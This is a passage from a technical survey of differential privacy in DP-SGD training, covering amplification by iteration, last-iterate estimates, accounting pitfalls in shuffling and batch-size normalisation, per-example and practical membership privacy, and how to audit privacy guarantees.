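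An attack with an advantage of 0.2 against this model would therefore have reached more than half of the maximum possible advantage. It would look weak compared with the converted bound of 0.97, and a reader might blame the attack or the accountant for a gap caused by the conversion.

### How later steps can hide earlier ones

If the attacker sees only the final model, the noise from later steps may help hide what earlier steps revealed, and none of the accountants above allows for this. Feldman and colleagues (2018) named this effect privacy amplification by iteration and proved it for losses that are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth (with a gradient that changes gradually).

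Suppose two training runs differ in one record, which affects only the first step and leaves the two models a distance of 1 apart, in units where each step's noise has standard deviation σ. Both runs then follow the same update rule. With a convex, smooth loss and a moderate learning rate, an update never moves two models further apart, so the distance stays at 1 or shrinks while each step adds fresh noise.

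The proof uses the noise at each step to hide a small part of that distance. Hiding a shift of length a behind one step's noise adds αa²/(2σ²) to the Rényi divergence. Because this amount grows with the square of the shift, splitting the shift across steps gives a smaller total. If each of T steps hides a shift of 1/T, the total is T × α/(2σ²T²) = α/(2σ²T), which is 1/T of the divergence from hiding the whole shift of length 1 in one step.

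This helps a record whose contribution is early and brief, but when a record contributes throughout training, no later noise masks its last contribution. Altschuler and Talwar (2022) handled that case by also assuming that the trainer keeps the parameters inside a region of diameter D, projecting them back whenever they leave it. Any two models are then at most D apart, whatever happened before. The privacy loss can therefore be bounded using only the last τ steps, by adding the loss from a starting distance of D to the loss from the record's contributions during those steps. With learning rate η, n records and gradients of length at most M, the first term is proportional to D²/(τη²) and the second to τM²/n². They balance when τ is about Dn/(ηM), and training beyond that point does not increase the bound.

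The plateau can come late. With 50,000 records and D, η and M all equal to 1, it begins, up to a constant factor, after 50,000 steps, which is 500 passes over the data at a sampling rate of 1%. A run of a few thousand steps would therefore gain little from it. A larger region or a smaller learning rate delays the plateau further.

The bound can plateau faster for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, because each update then shrinks the distance between two models by a constant factor. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán, 2025) summarises results by Chourasia and colleagues (2021) and by Ye and Shokri (2022), in which the bound approaches a constant exponentially quickly under this assumption. The assumption holds for logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, but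 not for neural networks.

### Beyond convex losses

Several proofs have since relaxed the convexity assumption, but each keeps other assumptions that ordinary deep learning violates. When the loss is non-convex, an update can increase the distance between two models by a factor of up to 1 + ηL, where L bounds how quickly the gradient changes. Differences from earlier steps can therefore grow, and the noise in later steps must then mask a larger difference.

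In *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume only that the loss is smooth. For DP-SGD as normally run, with no limit on the parameters, their bound grows in proportion to T, as it does under ordinary composition. If the trainer projects the parameters into a region of diameter D, the bound levels off, but its constant grows with D², whereas the bound for convex losses grows with D.

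That constant can be very large, because its main term is at least αD²/(2η²s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise on the averaged gradient. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Liang and colleagues used s = 0.002, η = 0.1 and diameters D of 20 or more, which makes this term more than 5 billion. A bound that large gives no useful guarantee, but they ran the experiments to see whether the measured leakage followed the predicted trends. It did, falling with a smaller region and levelling off as training went on.

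The related results need similar restrictions. Kong and Ribero (2024) require a loss that is close to convex, a bounded region and a fixed cyclic order of the data. Chien and Li (2024) relax smoothness somewhat, but their bound has no closed formula and must be computed by solving an optimisation problem. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) need either a bounded region or strong shrinkage of the parameters at each step. Cebere and colleagues call these assumptions unrealistic for large non-convex models.

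Smoothness is a strong assumption, because many networks use functions with kinks, where the gradient jumps. Bravo and colleagues examined how much smoothness the iteration argument needs. The bound still levels off, at a higher value, for convex losses whose gradients change continuously but not quite smoothly, but the technique gives no amplification for convex losses with kinks, even with an unlimited number of records. They showed that their analysis of the technique can't be improved, so a better result for such losses needs a different kind of proof.

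The newest extension covers zeroth-order training, which estimates the gradient by evaluating the loss at slightly perturbed parameters and so saves the memory that per-example gradients take up. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) proves the first privacy bound for this method that stops growing with the number of steps. The proof required changing the algorithm to add a little noise in every direction, because the usual noise points only along the random direction of each update and leaves all other directions exposed. It assumes smooth losses with bounded gradients and a bounded region, and for non-convex losses the bound is computed by a numerical search instead of given by a formula.

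### An estimate that assumes a linear loss

Researchers have no usable theorem for neural networks, so they have turned to an estimate. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) calculates what the final model would reveal if the loss were linear, meaning that each record's gradient stayed the same throughout training.

With a linear loss the final model is the starting model plus a sum of gradients and noise, scaled by the learning rate. The attacker can subtract everything that does not depend on the canary and look only along the canary's direction. Measured in units of the clipping length, what remains is one number. Without the canary it comes from

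N(0, Tσ²),

the total noise of T steps. With the canary it is the same noise plus the number of times the sampler picked the canary, which follows a Binomial(T, q) distribution. For linear losses, the epsilon of this pair is an exact guarantee. For neural networks it is a heuristic.

With T = 2,500, q = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the sampler picks the canary 25 times on average, and the total noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2,500 = 25. The canary therefore shifts the result by about one standard deviation, so μ is about 1. The number of picks varies by about 5 either way, which raises epsilon from 4.4 to about 4.8 at δ = 0.00001.

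For an attacker who sees every step, the central limit theorem for privacy gives

μ = q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)) = 0.01 × 50 × √53.6,

or about 3.7, and an epsilon of about 22. This approximation is rough when the noise is so small. A numerical calculation from the exact moments of the per-step loss gives about 20, and Rényi accounting gives about 24. The choice of accountant therefore moves epsilon by a few units, whereas hiding the steps would lower it by about 15 if the loss were linear.

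The two attackers differ so much because each time the canary is sampled, it shifts that step's update by two standard deviations of the step's noise. An attacker who sees every update can look for the few steps where this probably happened. The final model mixes the noise from about 2,475 steps without the canary with the 25 steps that include it.

Hiding the intermediate models gives no advantage when every batch contains the whole dataset, because the canary then contributes at every step and the final model reveals as much as the whole sequence of models. The estimate thus predicts the largest benefit for small batches.

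Steinke and colleagues tested this by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuning Google's Gemma 2 language model on a set of conversations. They varied the batch size while keeping model quality about the same.

| Model | Batch size | Accounting bound | Linear-loss estimate | Measured epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
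| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The accounting bound for Gemma 2 rises from 8 to 26 as the batches shrink, while the estimate and the measured epsilon hardly change. This suggests that much of the increase reflects information that only an observer of every step would have. The evidence is indirect, because a weak attack could also give a measured epsilon of about 2 at every batch size. The researchers used rare tokens that do not occur in the conversations as canaries for the language model, and they left the design of better canaries to later work.

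They also checked the estimate with an artificial training run in which the canary's gradient was constant and all other gradients were zero. Across 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without, the measured epsilon came close to the estimate, except when training had very few steps. On real images, planting a gradient was a much weaker attack, and mislabelled images worked better than planted gradients, the reverse of the usual order. Much of the strength of planted gradients had come from the attacker seeing the intermediate models.

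The gap between about 6 and about 2 remains even if the estimate is right. Hiding the steps cannot explain it, so it must come from the choice of canary, the attack or the limited number of runs.

### Models that remember their own training

Steinke and colleagues give several cases in which the estimate is too low. The mildest uses a regulariser, an extra term in the loss that DP-SGD does not clip because it does not depend on the private data. If the regulariser resets the model to zero at every step, the final model reflects only the last step. The estimate is then too low whenever one step has a larger epsilon than the linear formula gives for T steps, which can happen because more steps add noise as well as signal. In the example above, a single step has an epsilon of about 3, so this regulariser would not push the loss above the estimate of 4.8.

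The true epsilon can also slightly exceed the estimate when a regulariser shrinks the model by half at each step. With T = 3, q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the linear formula gives 2.222, but the true epsilon is at least 2.274. Across the settings tested, the excess was at most 3%.

In the more serious cases, the model's parameters store a record of its training. For example, a regulariser could, at each step, copy each parameter into the next, multiply the copies by a large constant, and then clear the first parameter. The canary's gradient affects only the first parameter. New noise is tiny next to the magnified old values, so after T steps each parameter holds a nearly intact copy of one step's noisy update. The attacker can read the whole history from the final model, so the ordinary accounting bound is almost tight. Steinke and colleagues built a similar attack that stored the history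 using malicious training records instead of a regulariser, and their measured epsilon matched the accounting bound.

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, obtained the same result by changing only the loss function. The best test for an attacker who sees everything adds up one term per step, the logarithm of

1 − q + q × (probability of the update with the canary) / (probability without it).

Each term depends only on its own step, so the attacker needs only a running total. The gradient of the constructed loss decodes this total from the current parameters, adds the latest term and writes the new total into the next model. The final model then contains the result of the best possible test. Annamalai also audited the construction and measured an epsilon equal to the accounting bound, using point estimates without confidence intervals.

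Hiding the intermediate models therefore does not guarantee a lower epsilon for every loss function. DP-SGD's guarantee covers any loss, including this one, and the accounting is exact for that general claim. But nobody would train a useful model with such a loss, and it is still unknown whether the final weights of an ordinary image classifier or language model preserve this much of their training history. Proving that they don't would require a property of real networks that prevents this, and nobody has yet identified one that is both realistic and strong enough.

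### When hiding the steps gains nothing

Cebere and colleagues looked for the boundary by experiment. Their attacker chooses a sequence of gradients before training starts, knows which records went into each batch, and sees only the final model. They let the attacker choose the gradients because the accounting covers any gradient of length at most C, and in a non-convex model some record might produce almost any sequence of them. The attacker cannot change the learning rate from step to step, so it cannot, for example, freeze the model whenever the canary is absent.

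Their results depend on how often the canary appears:

- **Canary in every step.** The attacker puts the full clipping length into one parameter each time. The measured epsilon matches the accounting bound, so hiding the steps gives no protection. In small models the attacker has to choose the parameter carefully, but in large ones almost any will do.
- **Canary in some steps, ordinary training otherwise.** The same attack beats earlier ones by a wide margin but stays below the bound. Part of the shortfall arises because the attacker cannot influence the other records' gradients in the steps without the canary.
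- **Canary in some steps, loss landscape chosen by the attacker.** If the batch is large compared with the variance of the noise, the measured epsilon reaches the bound again. If it is small, a gap remains, which the researchers regard as strong evidence of amplification in non-convex training, though weaker than in the convex case.

Batch size plausibly matters because, in an adversarial loss landscape, a small displacement caused by the canary can make every other record's gradient push further in the same direction. A batch of B records can push by up to B clipping lengths per step, against noise with a standard deviation of σ clipping lengths. When B is much larger than σ, this push keeps the canary's effect detectable, but when B is small, the noise hides it.

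DP-SGD usually runs with batches of hundreds or thousands and a noise multiplier in single digits, so an adversarially chosen loss landscape would defeat the protection from hiding intermediate steps in most real settings. This counts against a general proof of that protection, but it matters much less to a company training with an ordinary loss, where the attacker does not choose how the other gradients respond. A trainer who wants to rely on hidden steps today has a heuristic that fits the available attacks and a few theorems whose conditions the model does not meet.

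### Batches that come from shuffling

The accounting bound is a valid upper limit only if the accountant covers the way the training code samples its batches. The standard calculation assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is sampled independently. Many data loaders instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches of equal size. According to *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), Chua and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the privacy of DP-SGD with shuffling and reported that some implementations shuffle but publish the guarantee for Poisson sampling.

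A small worst case shows how the two differ. One pass over the data consists of 100 batches with σ = 0.5, and every record other than the target contributes −1 along a single direction. The target contributes +1 if it is present. If it is absent, an empty record that contributes 0 replaces it. Under shuffling every batch has the same size, so the attacker knows the sum of an ordinary batch and can subtract it. Exactly one batch then stands out, by 2 if the target is present and by 1 if it is absent.

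The attacker guesses "present" if any batch total exceeds 4. This happens in about 3.2 runs out of 100,000 with the target and about one in a billion without it. At δ = 0.00001, these rates imply an epsilon of at least 10. That equals the epsilon of a single unsampled step with σ = 0.5, so the record's random position gave no protection. For Poisson sampling with q = 0.01 and 100 steps, a numerical calculation gives an epsilon of about 6.5. A program that shuffled its data but reported the Poisson figure would understate its worst-case loss by about a third.

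An audit that measured 3 would not reveal the error, because 3 is below both figures. An auditor who plants a gradient using their own code, which samples correctly, would miss the error however strong the attack.

### Protecting membership when the secret is a label

Most software, including Opacus, Meta's DP-SGD library, computes epsilon for adding or removing a record. That guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell whether someone's record was in the data. Often the attacker already knows the record was included and wants to learn something in it, such as a diagnosis used as a label. The relevant comparison is then between two versions of the same record, as in the replacement audits by Pradhan and colleagues.

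Without sampling, μ is, in the worst case, twice as large under the replacement convention as under add/remove. A run with μ = 0.5 under add/remove has an epsilon of 2, which rises to 4.4 under replacement, both at δ = 0.00001. A general theorem converts an add/remove guarantee into a replacement guarantee for any algorithm by doubling epsilon and multiplying δ by 1 + e^ε. Here that gives an epsilon of 4, but at a δ more than eight times as large. For DP-SGD, a numerical accountant written for replacement gives a tighter bound.

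How much this matters in practice depends on the model. Pradhan and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a large pretrained image model on 500 CIFAR-10 images and replaced one record with a crafted, mislabelled or carefully chosen natural one. At high sampling rates, an attacker who saw only the final model measured more privacy loss than the add/remove bound allows, even when limited to real inputs. A text classifier gave similar results. When they trained a network on Purchase-100 from random weights, attacks that replaced real inputs stayed below the add/remove bound, and only those that planted gradients exceeded it. The measured loss fell for all the attacks at lower sampling rates, partly because 2,500 training runs were too few to show the full leakage.

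The add/remove figure correctly limits how well an attacker can tell whether a person's record was in the training data, but it understates the loss when someone uses it as a limit on what an attacker can learn about a known participant's label or attributes.

### Dividing by the size of the batch

The accountant analyses the noisy sum of the clipped gradients, but DP-SGD divides that sum by a batch size before updating the model. The division is harmless if the divisor is the same constant whether or not the target is present, because the attacker could undo it. Wang and colleagues examined programs whose divisor depends on the data. Some divide by the expected batch size Nq, where N is the number of records, and others by the actual size of each batch.

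Dividing by Nq changes the scale of the noise when a record joins the dataset. With N records the noise in each parameter has standard deviation σC/(Nq), and with N + 1 it has σC/((N + 1)q). The difference is one part in N, too small to notice in a single parameter. A model has many parameters, however, and all of them carry noise of the same scale. An attacker who can subtract the gradients can estimate the scale from d parameters with a relative error of about 1/√(2d). The change in scale is then worth roughly

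μ = √(2d) / N

per step, in addition to anything that the record's own gradient reveals.

One of the models Wang and colleagues studied has 1,485,217 parameters. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the formula gives a μ of about 0.029 per step and about 1.4 over 2,500 steps, which corresponds to an epsilon of 6.7 from the scale of the noise alone. For a model with 26,010 parameters, μ is only about 0.19 over the same run. The accountant leaves out this loss because its result does not depend on the number of parameters. In Wang and colleagues' theory, too, the guarantee weakens as the model grows and strengthens as the dataset grows.

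Their experimental evidence is narrower. They audited a single update of four published methods, with 10,000 trials each, and measured more leakage than the claimed guarantee in all four. The datasets had only four or five records, because auditing larger ones takes too much computation. At that size the formula gives a μ of 50 for a model with 20,000 parameters, so a violation was almost certain, and its size is little evidence of how much a normal training run leaks. For full-size datasets they rely on theory, which still predicts a noticeably weaker guarantee than claimed for the three methods that divide by the expected size. For the fourth, which divides by the actual size, the predicted guarantee is close to the claim.

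Recent versions of Opacus divide by the expected batch size rounded down to a whole number. For most pairs of neighbouring datasets the rounded value is identical, so the divisor leaks nothing, but differential privacy must hold for every pair. With q = 0.005, a dataset of 59,999 records has a divisor of 299 and one of 60,000 has a divisor of 300. The noise then changes by one part in 300, which gives a μ of more than 5 in a single step for the larger model. Cebere and colleagues had earlier found a discrepancy in Opacus on small datasets, where they measured about 2.5 against a reported 1.2, but close agreement on large ones.

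Audits that score the noisy sum cannot detect this fault, because it arises after the sum is computed. If the trainer fixes the divisor in advance as a public constant, which amounts to choosing a learning rate, the standard accounting bound is valid again.

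## Worst-case guarantees and ordinary data

On a common view, the accounting bound and the measured epsilon can both be right because they apply to different situations. The bound covers the worst dataset and the best-informed attacker, while a real attacker usually faces an ordinary dataset and knows little about its contents.

Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum (2021), in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference*, took this view after fine-tuning an image classifier on CIFAR-100. They added so little noise that the accounting bound was about 186,000, yet their attack still guessed wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for blind guessing. They argued that the bound is tight, but only for an unrealistic attacker who knows every record except one. Their experiments don't test this, because they never varied what the attacker knew.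 A test needs an upper limit on leakage either for particular records, which per-example accounting supplies, or for an attacker with partial knowledge, which practical membership privacy supplies.

### A separate epsilon for each record

Standard accounting assumes a gradient of full clipping length C at every step, but many gradients are shorter. When every batch contains the whole dataset, the Rényi divergence grows with the square of the gradient's length, so halving that length cuts the divergence to a quarter.

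Random sampling makes the saving larger. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Gradients Look Alike*, restate the standard formula for one sampled step with the record's own gradient length, rC, in place of C. At order 2 it simplifies to

ln(1 + q²(e^(r²/σ²) − 1)).

With sampling rate q = 0.01 and noise multiplier σ = 0.5, a gradient at the clipping norm adds 0.0053 to the privacy loss per step. A gradient half as long adds 0.00017, about 31 times less, and one a tenth as long adds about 1,300 times less.

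Yu, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent*, turned this idea into an algorithm that runs alongside DP-SGD without changing it:

1. Give every record a running total of zero.
2. Every so often, compute the gradient of every record under the current model and note its clipped length, rounded to the nearest hundredth of C.
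3. At each training step, compute the Rényi divergence for a gradient of that length and add it to the record's total.
4. After training, convert each total to an epsilon.

Rounding leaves at most 100 different gradient lengths, so the accountant does 100 numerical calculations instead of about 10 million. This takes under three seconds, compared with more than seven hours without rounding. Updating the lengths only once every two passes over the data still gave estimates that correlated above 0.99 with exact ones.

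The table gives the spread they found at δ = 0.00001. Each percentile is the epsilon that this share of the records stays below.

| Dataset | 10th percentile | 30th | Median | 70th | 90th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 5.9 |

On MNIST, most records have a small fraction of the privacy loss of the most exposed ones, and only about 3% reach the worst case. The task is easy, so the training loss falls quickly and the gradients shrink with it. On CIFAR-10, individual privacy losses range from 1.0 to 7.8, but about 35% of the images reach the worst case and the median image is only a seventh below it. Steinke and colleagues audited a CIFAR-10 classifier with a bound of 8 and measured 1.7. Short gradients explain little of this gap, at least for an attacker who sees every step.

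The spread also depends on the clipping length. Yu and colleagues used C = 1 on CIFAR-10. A short clipping length makes records look alike because it cuts most gradients to the same size. A longer one spreads the values out but reduces accuracy.

### Adding up losses that depend on the run

A record's gradient at step 500 depends on the model at that step, which depends on all the earlier noise and data. The per-step losses are therefore random, but the usual composition theorems require an accountant to fix them in advance. If the accountant fixes each one at its largest possible value, the result is the worst-case bound again.

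Yu and colleagues treat the models from the actual run as given and add up the privacy losses along that training path. They argue that a deployed model is tied to one observed path. But a record with short gradients on that path might have had long ones on another, and an attacker can learn something from which path training took. Thudi and colleagues object that the guarantee would hold only if the intermediate models were not random.

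Feldman and Zrnic (2020), in *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Rényi Filter*, had already found a rigorous way to use individual losses, but it requires changing the training. They proved that these losses, though random, can be added up as long as no possible run takes any record's total above a fixed budget. A filter ensures this by dropping a record just before its total would exceed the budget. In their version of gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, the budget limits the sum of a record's squared gradient lengths. With a budget of 100C², a record whose gradients always have length C takes part in 100 steps, while one whose gradients are a tenth as long could take part in 10,000.

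The filter gives everyone the same guarantee, so it does not lower anyone's official epsilon. It lets records with small gradients contribute for longer at the same noise level, using privacy budget that would otherwise be left over for extra training. *S-BDT* (2023) applies the same filter to boosted decision trees, models that combine many small trees trained one after another.

Thudi and colleagues wanted a guarantee for DP-SGD as people ordinarily run it. They fix a dataset and one added record, and bound the total privacy loss by a sum of averages, one for each step. Each average covers the models that training might have reached at that step, with extra weight on those that expose the record most. A model that exposes the record heavily therefore adds little if training almost never reaches it. However, the theorem evaluates early steps at up to twice the original Rényi order, which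 can make the bound worse than the standard one at those steps. They proved the inequality, but its averages have to be estimated by training repeatedly, ten times in the MNIST experiments.

With this analysis, some records had an epsilon more than ten times lower than the accounting bound. Most of the improvement came in the second half of training, and correctly classified images gained more than misclassified ones. Even the best attack must fail on such records, which is a firmer result than any number of failed attacks. But the guarantee holds only for the dataset analyzed. It no longer applies if an attacker can alter the other records, because doing so can change the path of training and lengthen the target's gradients.

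*Gradients Look Alike* suggests in its title that a record is safer when others resemble it. With the summed gradients that DP-SGD uses, resemblance helps only indirectly, because the model learns common patterns early and the gradients of typical records then shrink. Adding a record still shifts the sum by the full length of its gradient, however many others point the same way.

If the trainer adds noise to the average of the batch's gradients instead of their sum, a record's resemblance to the rest of the batch directly affects its privacy loss. A record whose gradient equals the batch average doesn't change that average. For this rule, Thudi and colleagues proved a bound based on how similar whole batches are. On CIFAR-10, it was more than ten times lower than the standard analysis in the middle and at the end of training. Larger batches lowered it further, the reverse of the usual effect,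 because their averages are more alike. But a batch may contain a single record, so noise added to the average must be scaled to C rather than C divided by the batch size, which is far too much noise for practical training.

All of these methods assume an attacker who sees every step. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues, 2025) approximates the privacy loss for a specific pair of datasets when the trainer releases only the final model, a few chosen models or their average. It does this by computing the mean and covariance of the final parameters directly. The method covers linear regression with a single pass over the data and no clipping, and it relies on a conjecture that the approximation has the right distribution.

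### An attacker who knows only the pool

Per-example accounting still grants the attacker knowledge of every other record. Lowy and colleagues remove that assumption with practical membership privacy (PMP), a guarantee against their attacker who knows the pool X of 2n records but not which n of them form the training set D. An algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-PMP for X if, for every record x in X and every set S of outputs,

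Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∈ D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D) ∈ S | x ∉ D] + δ

and the same holds with "in" and "not in" exchanged. It looks like the definition of differential privacy, but the probabilities here also average over the random draw of D.

When δ = 0, the one-run audit's limit on the fraction of correct guesses, e^ε / (e^ε + 1), also applies to this attacker. The limit is 99.9% at ε = 7.5 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1. Every ε-differentially private algorithm has a PMP value of at most ε, because averaging cannot increase the largest ratio.

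Their headline result is that the PMP value can be 75 times smaller, so that 7.5 becomes 0.1. It concerns the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list with a probability proportional to exp(−εℓ/(2Δ)). Here ℓ is the option's loss on the data and Δ is the most that one record can change any option's loss. In their closest simulation to this result, the trainer draws six records from a pool of 12 in five dimensions. The mechanism chooses among 32 vectors of length 1 and favours those with a small average distance to the records. The researchers multiplied two records by 100 to create extreme outliers and clipped every record to length 50. An epsilon of 10 gave a PMP value of 0.123.

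Most of the drop seems to come from a loose formula, though Lowy and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's uncertainty. Replacing a record can change the loss of one option by up to 51/6, so Δ is 8.5. The mechanism's choice, however, depends only on the differences between losses. Any two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so replacing a record can change the difference between two losses by at most 4/6. The probability of any choice then changes by a factor of at most e^(10 × 0.667 / 17), or e^0.39. Under the paper's definition of the mechanism, the true epsilon is therefore at most 0.39 for any dataset, even if the attacker knows everything else. Conservative accounting explains the step from 10 to 0.39, and the attacker's uncertainty and the choice of data account for the remaining factor of three. In another simulation, where 28.5 became 2.14, the same argument caps the true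 epsilon at about 5.2.

The Gaussian case is better evidence because the formula for a Gaussian release is exact. Lowy and colleagues averaged 100 records from a pool of 200, each with 20 normally distributed coordinates, and added noise. They report a PMP value below 0.9 at an epsilon of 10 for an attacker who knew the other 99 records.

A rough calculation shows that the attacker's uncertainty about the other records hides the target better than the added noise does. In this setting, an epsilon of 10 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6 on the sum of the records, while drawing 100 records from 200 makes the rest of the sum vary by about 7 in every direction. A normal approximation gives a PMP value of about 1.1 for a typical record and 1.7 for the most unusual one in the pool, both somewhat above the published figure but far below 10.

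These values use δ = 0.01, which is very lenient for 100 records. An algorithm that published one of its records at random would also have δ = 0.01, with ε = 0.

It is also unclear how far this protection extends to neural networks. With 20 coordinates, the other records vary in every direction the target could point. In a network with very many parameters, ordinary gradients barely hid the gradient that Nasr, Hayes and colleagues planted. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records would do just as little to hide a real record whose gradient points in an unusual direction.

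### No noise and a small PMP value

Lowy and colleagues prove that an algorithm can have a PMP value of ln 2 (about 0.69) but no finite epsilon. For example, suppose six people hold the numbers 0 to 5, one each. The algorithm draws three of these people, adds their numbers and publishes the remainder after division by 6, without any noise.

Suppose the result is 1. Only three trios give it: {0, 2, 5}, {0, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. An attacker who knows only the pool can be 2/3 confident that the person holding 0 took part, and no result allows a more confident guess about anyone. An attacker who knows two members of the trio can subtract their numbers from the result to find the third. With six records drawn from a larger pool, a similar construction brings the PMP value below 0.08.

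The example shows that PMP protects a person only while the attacker remains uncertain about the other people's data. If two members of the trio later disclose their numbers, they expose the third member's number, although the algorithm has released nothing new. For the same reason, PMP values don't add up over repeated releases as epsilons do. This matters for DP-SGD because its accounting adds up the privacy loss of thousands of steps. The paper analyzes the exponential and Gaussian mechanisms only as single releases, so its results don't transfer to a training run.

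Lowy and colleagues answer part of this. They propose PMP as a way to interpret a large epsilon, not as a substitute for differential privacy, and requiring a finite epsilon as well rules out the noiseless sum. They also point out that PMP protects every record in the pool, whereas some earlier definitions protect records only on average and so permit an algorithm that occasionally publishes one. They offer no remedy for the problem of repeated releases.

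### Values that are themselves private

Per-example accounting has a different weakness, which is that a record's epsilon depends on the record, so publishing it leaks information. A high epsilon indicates that the record was hard for the model to learn, which in a medical dataset might reveal a rare diagnosis.

Yu and colleagues give two replies. First, the trainer can tell each person their own value, since it depends on other people's data only through the sequence of models, which DP-SGD already protects. Feldman and Zrnic make the same point about their individual totals. This argument assumes the intermediate models are released, so it doesn't help a trainer who relies on keeping them hidden. Second, the trainer can publish noisy statistics for the whole dataset. With a privacy loss of ε = 0.1 for the release, the published averages and percentiles were within about 1% of the true ones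 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Acting on the values is harder. A trainer might compute them, drop the most exposed records and train again. Thudi and colleagues warn that the choice of what to drop depends on the data, so the new model does too, in a way the accounting bound does not cover. The filter avoids this problem by defining a record's loss over all datasets that contain it, so whether a record stays depends only on that record and the models already released. If the loss depended on the particular dataset, one person's presence could change who else stays in, and dropping that person would not stop information about them from leaking.

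### Records that stand out

Averages over ordinary data mostly reflect the people who least need protection. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* finds that samples far from the centre of their class are particularly vulnerable to membership inference. Yu and colleagues found the same pattern under DP-SGD by computing a separate epsilon for each record. On every dataset they tried, a record's epsilon rose with its final training loss, with a correlation above 0.9 on a logarithmic scale. On CIFAR-10, the average epsilon was 44% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for cars, the class with the highest. In a face dataset labelled by gender, it was 35% higher for the racial group the model classified worst than for the one it classified best. Membership inference attacks on the models showed the same disparity.

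Liu and colleagues looked for outliers by counting the images that their attack classified correctly in all ten of their training runs. With DP-SGD, these images included more members and fewer non-members than with an alternative training method that adds no noise. They call this a serious problem because membership is usually more sensitive than non-membership. Their measure is crude, though, because the attack calls any image with a low loss a member, so an easy image that the model would have recognised even without training on it also counts as exposed.

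The accounting bound partly answers the worry about outliers, because it covers them as fully as anyone else. The danger arises when a trainer reduces the noise because the average privacy loss is low. Yu and colleagues suggest that a trusted data holder could collect more examples from the exposed groups. Giving those groups more weight in training, a standard remedy for poor accuracy, would increase their privacy loss. The filter has a similar drawback, since the records with the longest gradients use up their budgets first and are dropped. Kaiser, Ziller and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy Depends on Others*, note that models then forget what they learned from those records.

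People who feel exposed could instead choose a stricter epsilon, which the trainer enforces by sampling their records less often. Kaiser and colleagues found that these choices can increase the risk to others. The trainer usually wants a constant average batch size, so when many people choose strict budgets, everyone else's records must be sampled more often. The trainer recalibrates the noise so that each person's epsilon and delta still hold, but the rest of the trade-off curve changes, and a membership attack may become more effective without violating anyone's guarantee. Colluding participants can choose their budgets to raise the risk to a particular target, and these attacks succeeded against 62% of the targeted individuals. Kaiser and colleagues propose adding a third number to each person's guarantee to cap the extra risk that other people's choices can create.

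## How to test which explanation holds

To tell a weak attack from conservative accounting, an auditor needs experiments that would come out differently in the two cases.

### What could confirm or refute each explanation

If a weak attack explains the gap, some stronger attack by the same attacker will raise the estimate, and one such increase is enough to confirm this explanation. Modi and colleagues raised their estimate by replacing a mislabelled image with ClipBKD, although it was still well below the bound.

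If the accounting is conservative for a given attacker, no attack available to that attacker can show a privacy loss above some ceiling that is lower than the bound. A single attack that exceeds a proposed ceiling refutes it. Failed attacks cannot confirm the ceiling, because it must also hold for attacks that nobody has tried. Confirming it requires a proof or an exact calculation of the output distributions with and without the target record.

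*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) makes the same point about testing software. A privacy guarantee must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every output, so tests that only run the program can find a violation but cannot prove that there is none. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) considered a verifier who can run an algorithm on any dataset but cannot trust its description. They proved that if this verifier can confirm a guarantee efficiently, someone can also break it efficiently by finding two datasets whose outputs are easy to tell apart. For the privacy parameters that people normally consider reasonable, verification takes an infeasible number of runs.

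As a contrived example, suppose a training program works correctly unless the data contain one particular 32-by-32 colour image, in which case it publishes the whole dataset. There are 256^3072 such images, so an auditor who tries them one at a time will never find the fault, though it would be obvious to someone reading the code.

Both explanations can be partly right, so a test usually gives a range for the privacy loss. For a stated attacker, the range runs from the highest valid lower bound to the lowest proven upper bound.

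### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor should first write down which attacker the guarantee is meant to cover, and then vary, one at a time, what the attacker sees and what the attacker plants. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 papers and found that recent audits focus on an attacker who plants one real record and sees only the final output. Slightly stronger attackers have received much less attention, although audits are not tight for them either. Comparing these intermediate attackers shows where a gap opens between the measured privacy loss and the bound.

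The procedure has six steps:

1. Keep the attack and train more models. Choose the threshold by a rule fixed before seeing any scores, such as K-fold selection, so that selection bias does not inflate the result.
2. Keep the attacker and try better canaries, such as blank images, adversarial images, ClipBKD and an optimised image. Pick the best one on pilot models and measure it on new ones, because picking the best of several canaries creates the same bias as picking the best threshold.
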